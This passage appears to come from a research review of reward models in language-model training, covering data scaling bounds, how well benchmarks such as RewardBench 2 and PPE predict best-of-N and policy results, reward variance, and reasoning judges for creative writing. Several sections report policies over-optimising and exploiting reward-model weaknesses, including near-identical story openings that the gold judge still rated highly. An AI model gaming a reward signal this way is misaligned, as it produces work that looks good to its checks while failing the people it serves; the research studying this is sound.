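M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence from the original policy that the developer allows. The smaller of ln M and K limits the gain. The policy cannot use everything the reward model has learned if the budget is too small, and may over-optimise if it is too large.

The formula comes from a simple selection problem. The best of n random draws from a bell curve is, on average, roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so they cannot identify the best of a larger set. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed

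σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, K is 1.84, so the gain is at most 1.92 standard deviations. Even a perfect reward model would gain only 1.77, as in the table above.

If the constants are ignored, the data-limited gain is proportional to the square root of ln M. Increasing M from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises that square root from 3.03 to 3.72, so a hundred times as much data increases the gain by about 22%. A developer would get that increase only if the KL budget were large enough.

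To test the formula, the team had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The 70B gold model labelled the pairs, and the team trained the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B scalar models on 600 to 300,000 of them. For each trained model, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

For the 0.6B model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and the team's statistical test could not distinguish it from √(ln M). The choice matters for large datasets because ln M grows faster than its square root, rising by 50% between 10,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons. For the two larger models, trained on clean labels, √(ln M) fitted better than ln M. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln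 M fitted the 0.6B results slightly better.

Returns diminish steeply whichever version is right. The 22% figure is less certain, because it ignores the constants and extends the curve beyond the largest dataset tested. The team also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the result combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They chose the best N by looking at the gold reward, which a developer could not do. They tested best-of-N and a method that reweights existing responses, but did not train a policy.

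### Benchmarks predict best-of-N better than training

*RewardBench 2* compares benchmark scores with performance in both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, one 8B language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and 113 reward models each chose among the responses. Average benchmark score and average best-of-16 result correlated at 0.87. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor, while Focus and Ties predicted less well. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

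The 113 models ranged widely in accuracy, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The correlation shows that a benchmark can separate good reward models from poor ones, but it is less helpful for choosing between two good ones.

*RewardBench 2* used PPO to train policies from the same 8B model with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies. But among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so an extra 10 or 15 points on the benchmark brought little improvement.

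Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These reward models were trained from a different starting model than the policy, for example a Llama Instruct model when the policy came from the Tulu series. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top model on a leaderboard.

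Frick and colleagues used human votes to test whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy train better policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, nine reward models each selected their highest-scoring response, which the team paired with a lower-ranked one. They used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's pairs, then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

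| Reward model | PPE Correctness | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
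| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way. The best policy leads the starting policy by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between them. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, and the 20B InternLM2 model, whose 7B counterpart produced a policy 31 points better.

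Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE scores and the policies' Arena results. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of those results, ahead of the correctness tests. Higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of metrics and domains, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance. The table's rounded PPE Correctness scores have a correlation of about 0.6 with the Arena scores, but this falls to about 0.3 when one model, Athene-RM-70B, is removed. Frick and several of the same colleagues built the two Athene models, so an independent replication would be useful.

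A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category may predict the trained policy's performance better than its average accuracy does. When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its lower results across categories such as mathematics and coding, the correlation between accuracy and policy performance rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training.

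The policy test of the diffusion reward model adds little evidence on this question because it compared only three policies. They ranked in the same order as their reward models' benchmark averages, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between rewards, so if the policy's usual responses all receive nearly the same reward, training has little to reinforce, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

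Suppose a policy writes four typical responses. From worst to best, reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and reward model B scores them 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. A ranks all six pairs correctly and B ranks five. But A's scores differ from their average by at most 0.015 and B's by up to 0.4, so B's strongest training signal is about 27 times as large.

The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between the rewards of the policy's responses and their mean. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least

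constant × V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V falls to an eighth, the minimum time doubles. This applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward used in training.

Multiplying all of A's scores by 27 would fix this example, but a wide overall range of scores can hide the problem. A reward model may score excellent responses far above terrible ones and still give almost equal scores to the ordinary responses the policy writes. Because policies differ in the responses they write, the same reward model can train one policy well and another slowly.

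Unlike training, best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses. A and B would both select the best of the four responses, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small its margins. This helps explain why accuracy benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than training results.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B policy on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and the responses already in UltraFeedback. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores to make a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

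| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
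| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the ordinary gold model was slower than one of the proxies during the first couple of passes through the prompts. Accuracy still mattered with longer training, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

After one pass, reward variance had a 0.83 correlation with the improvement in gold reward. Accuracy had a negative correlation with it, −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

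The negative correlations come from an unusual set of reward models that includes the deliberately slow one. Razin and colleagues note that other sets can give different results. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together almost perfectly, so one cannot tell from those five which matters more.

The results do show the danger of testing a reward model on responses other than the policy's. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback's responses and the least accurate on the policy's. Reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. A public benchmark could mislead a developer in the same way, because its responses come from other language models.

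The theorems assume idealised training with exact gradients, and some apply only to a very simple kind of policy. The main experiment used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that leaves small reward differences small, whereas GRPO's rescaling would enlarge them. Razin and colleagues report that the theory's implications also held with GRPO, but their GRPO runs tested whether the best reward model varies between policies, not whether a compressed reward model slows training.

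### Reasoning judges lose their lead in training

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tests whether the extra accuracy of reasoning judges leads to better policies for creative writing. The researchers trained a 32B answer-only judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, labelling the story with more votes as the winner. This gold judge matched 79% of the vote-based labels on held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, on which they trained smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All the models are from the Qwen3 family.

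At every size, the reasoning judge matched the gold judge's labels on fixed story pairs more often than the answer-only judge. Training raised the 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Most of that gain depended on reinforcement learning, since imitating a 32B model's reasoning raised accuracy only to 64.7%.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for every prompt in the batch, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the pair was discarded. Otherwise, DPO made the preferred story more likely. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of the policy's stories. The gold judge compared these with other stories to give the policy an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

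Training with the answer-only judge produced a higher-rated policy than training with the reasoning judge in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the highest rating of the answer-only judge's policy minus that of the reasoning judge's policy.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
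| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals account for uncertainty in the stored comparisons but not for variation between training runs. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

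Accuracy was also unreliable for comparing versions of the same judge. The team saved the 4B reasoning judge at intervals during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that matched 79.2% of the gold labels trained a better policy than a later version that matched 82.3%. A developer who picks a judge by its accuracy on fixed data may therefore train it for too long.

The reversal here cannot come from the weakness of token probabilities as rewards, which *RRC* found, because online DPO uses the verdicts directly. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that reasoning judges may learn arguments that work on human-written stories but become unreliable as the policy's stories change.

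Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the five best ratings averaged 1,467 for the 4B answer-only judge, 1,513 for the 8B one and 1,630 for the 14B one. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, and their average fell from 1,488 at 8B to 1,437 at 14B.

The experiment does not show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse at training policies, because the answer-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. Either the format or the training method could explain the result. The gold judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may give higher scores to policies trained by judges that resemble it.

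A check with another judge supports that concern. The team asked Qwen3-235B to compare the best stories from two of the settings, both with a 4B policy. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 63%). The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges, although the gold judge had put it 135 points ahead, and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. This second judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and no people rated the stories.

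The gold ratings also did not reflect a fault that readers would probably notice. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line at the stage where the policy was rated highest.
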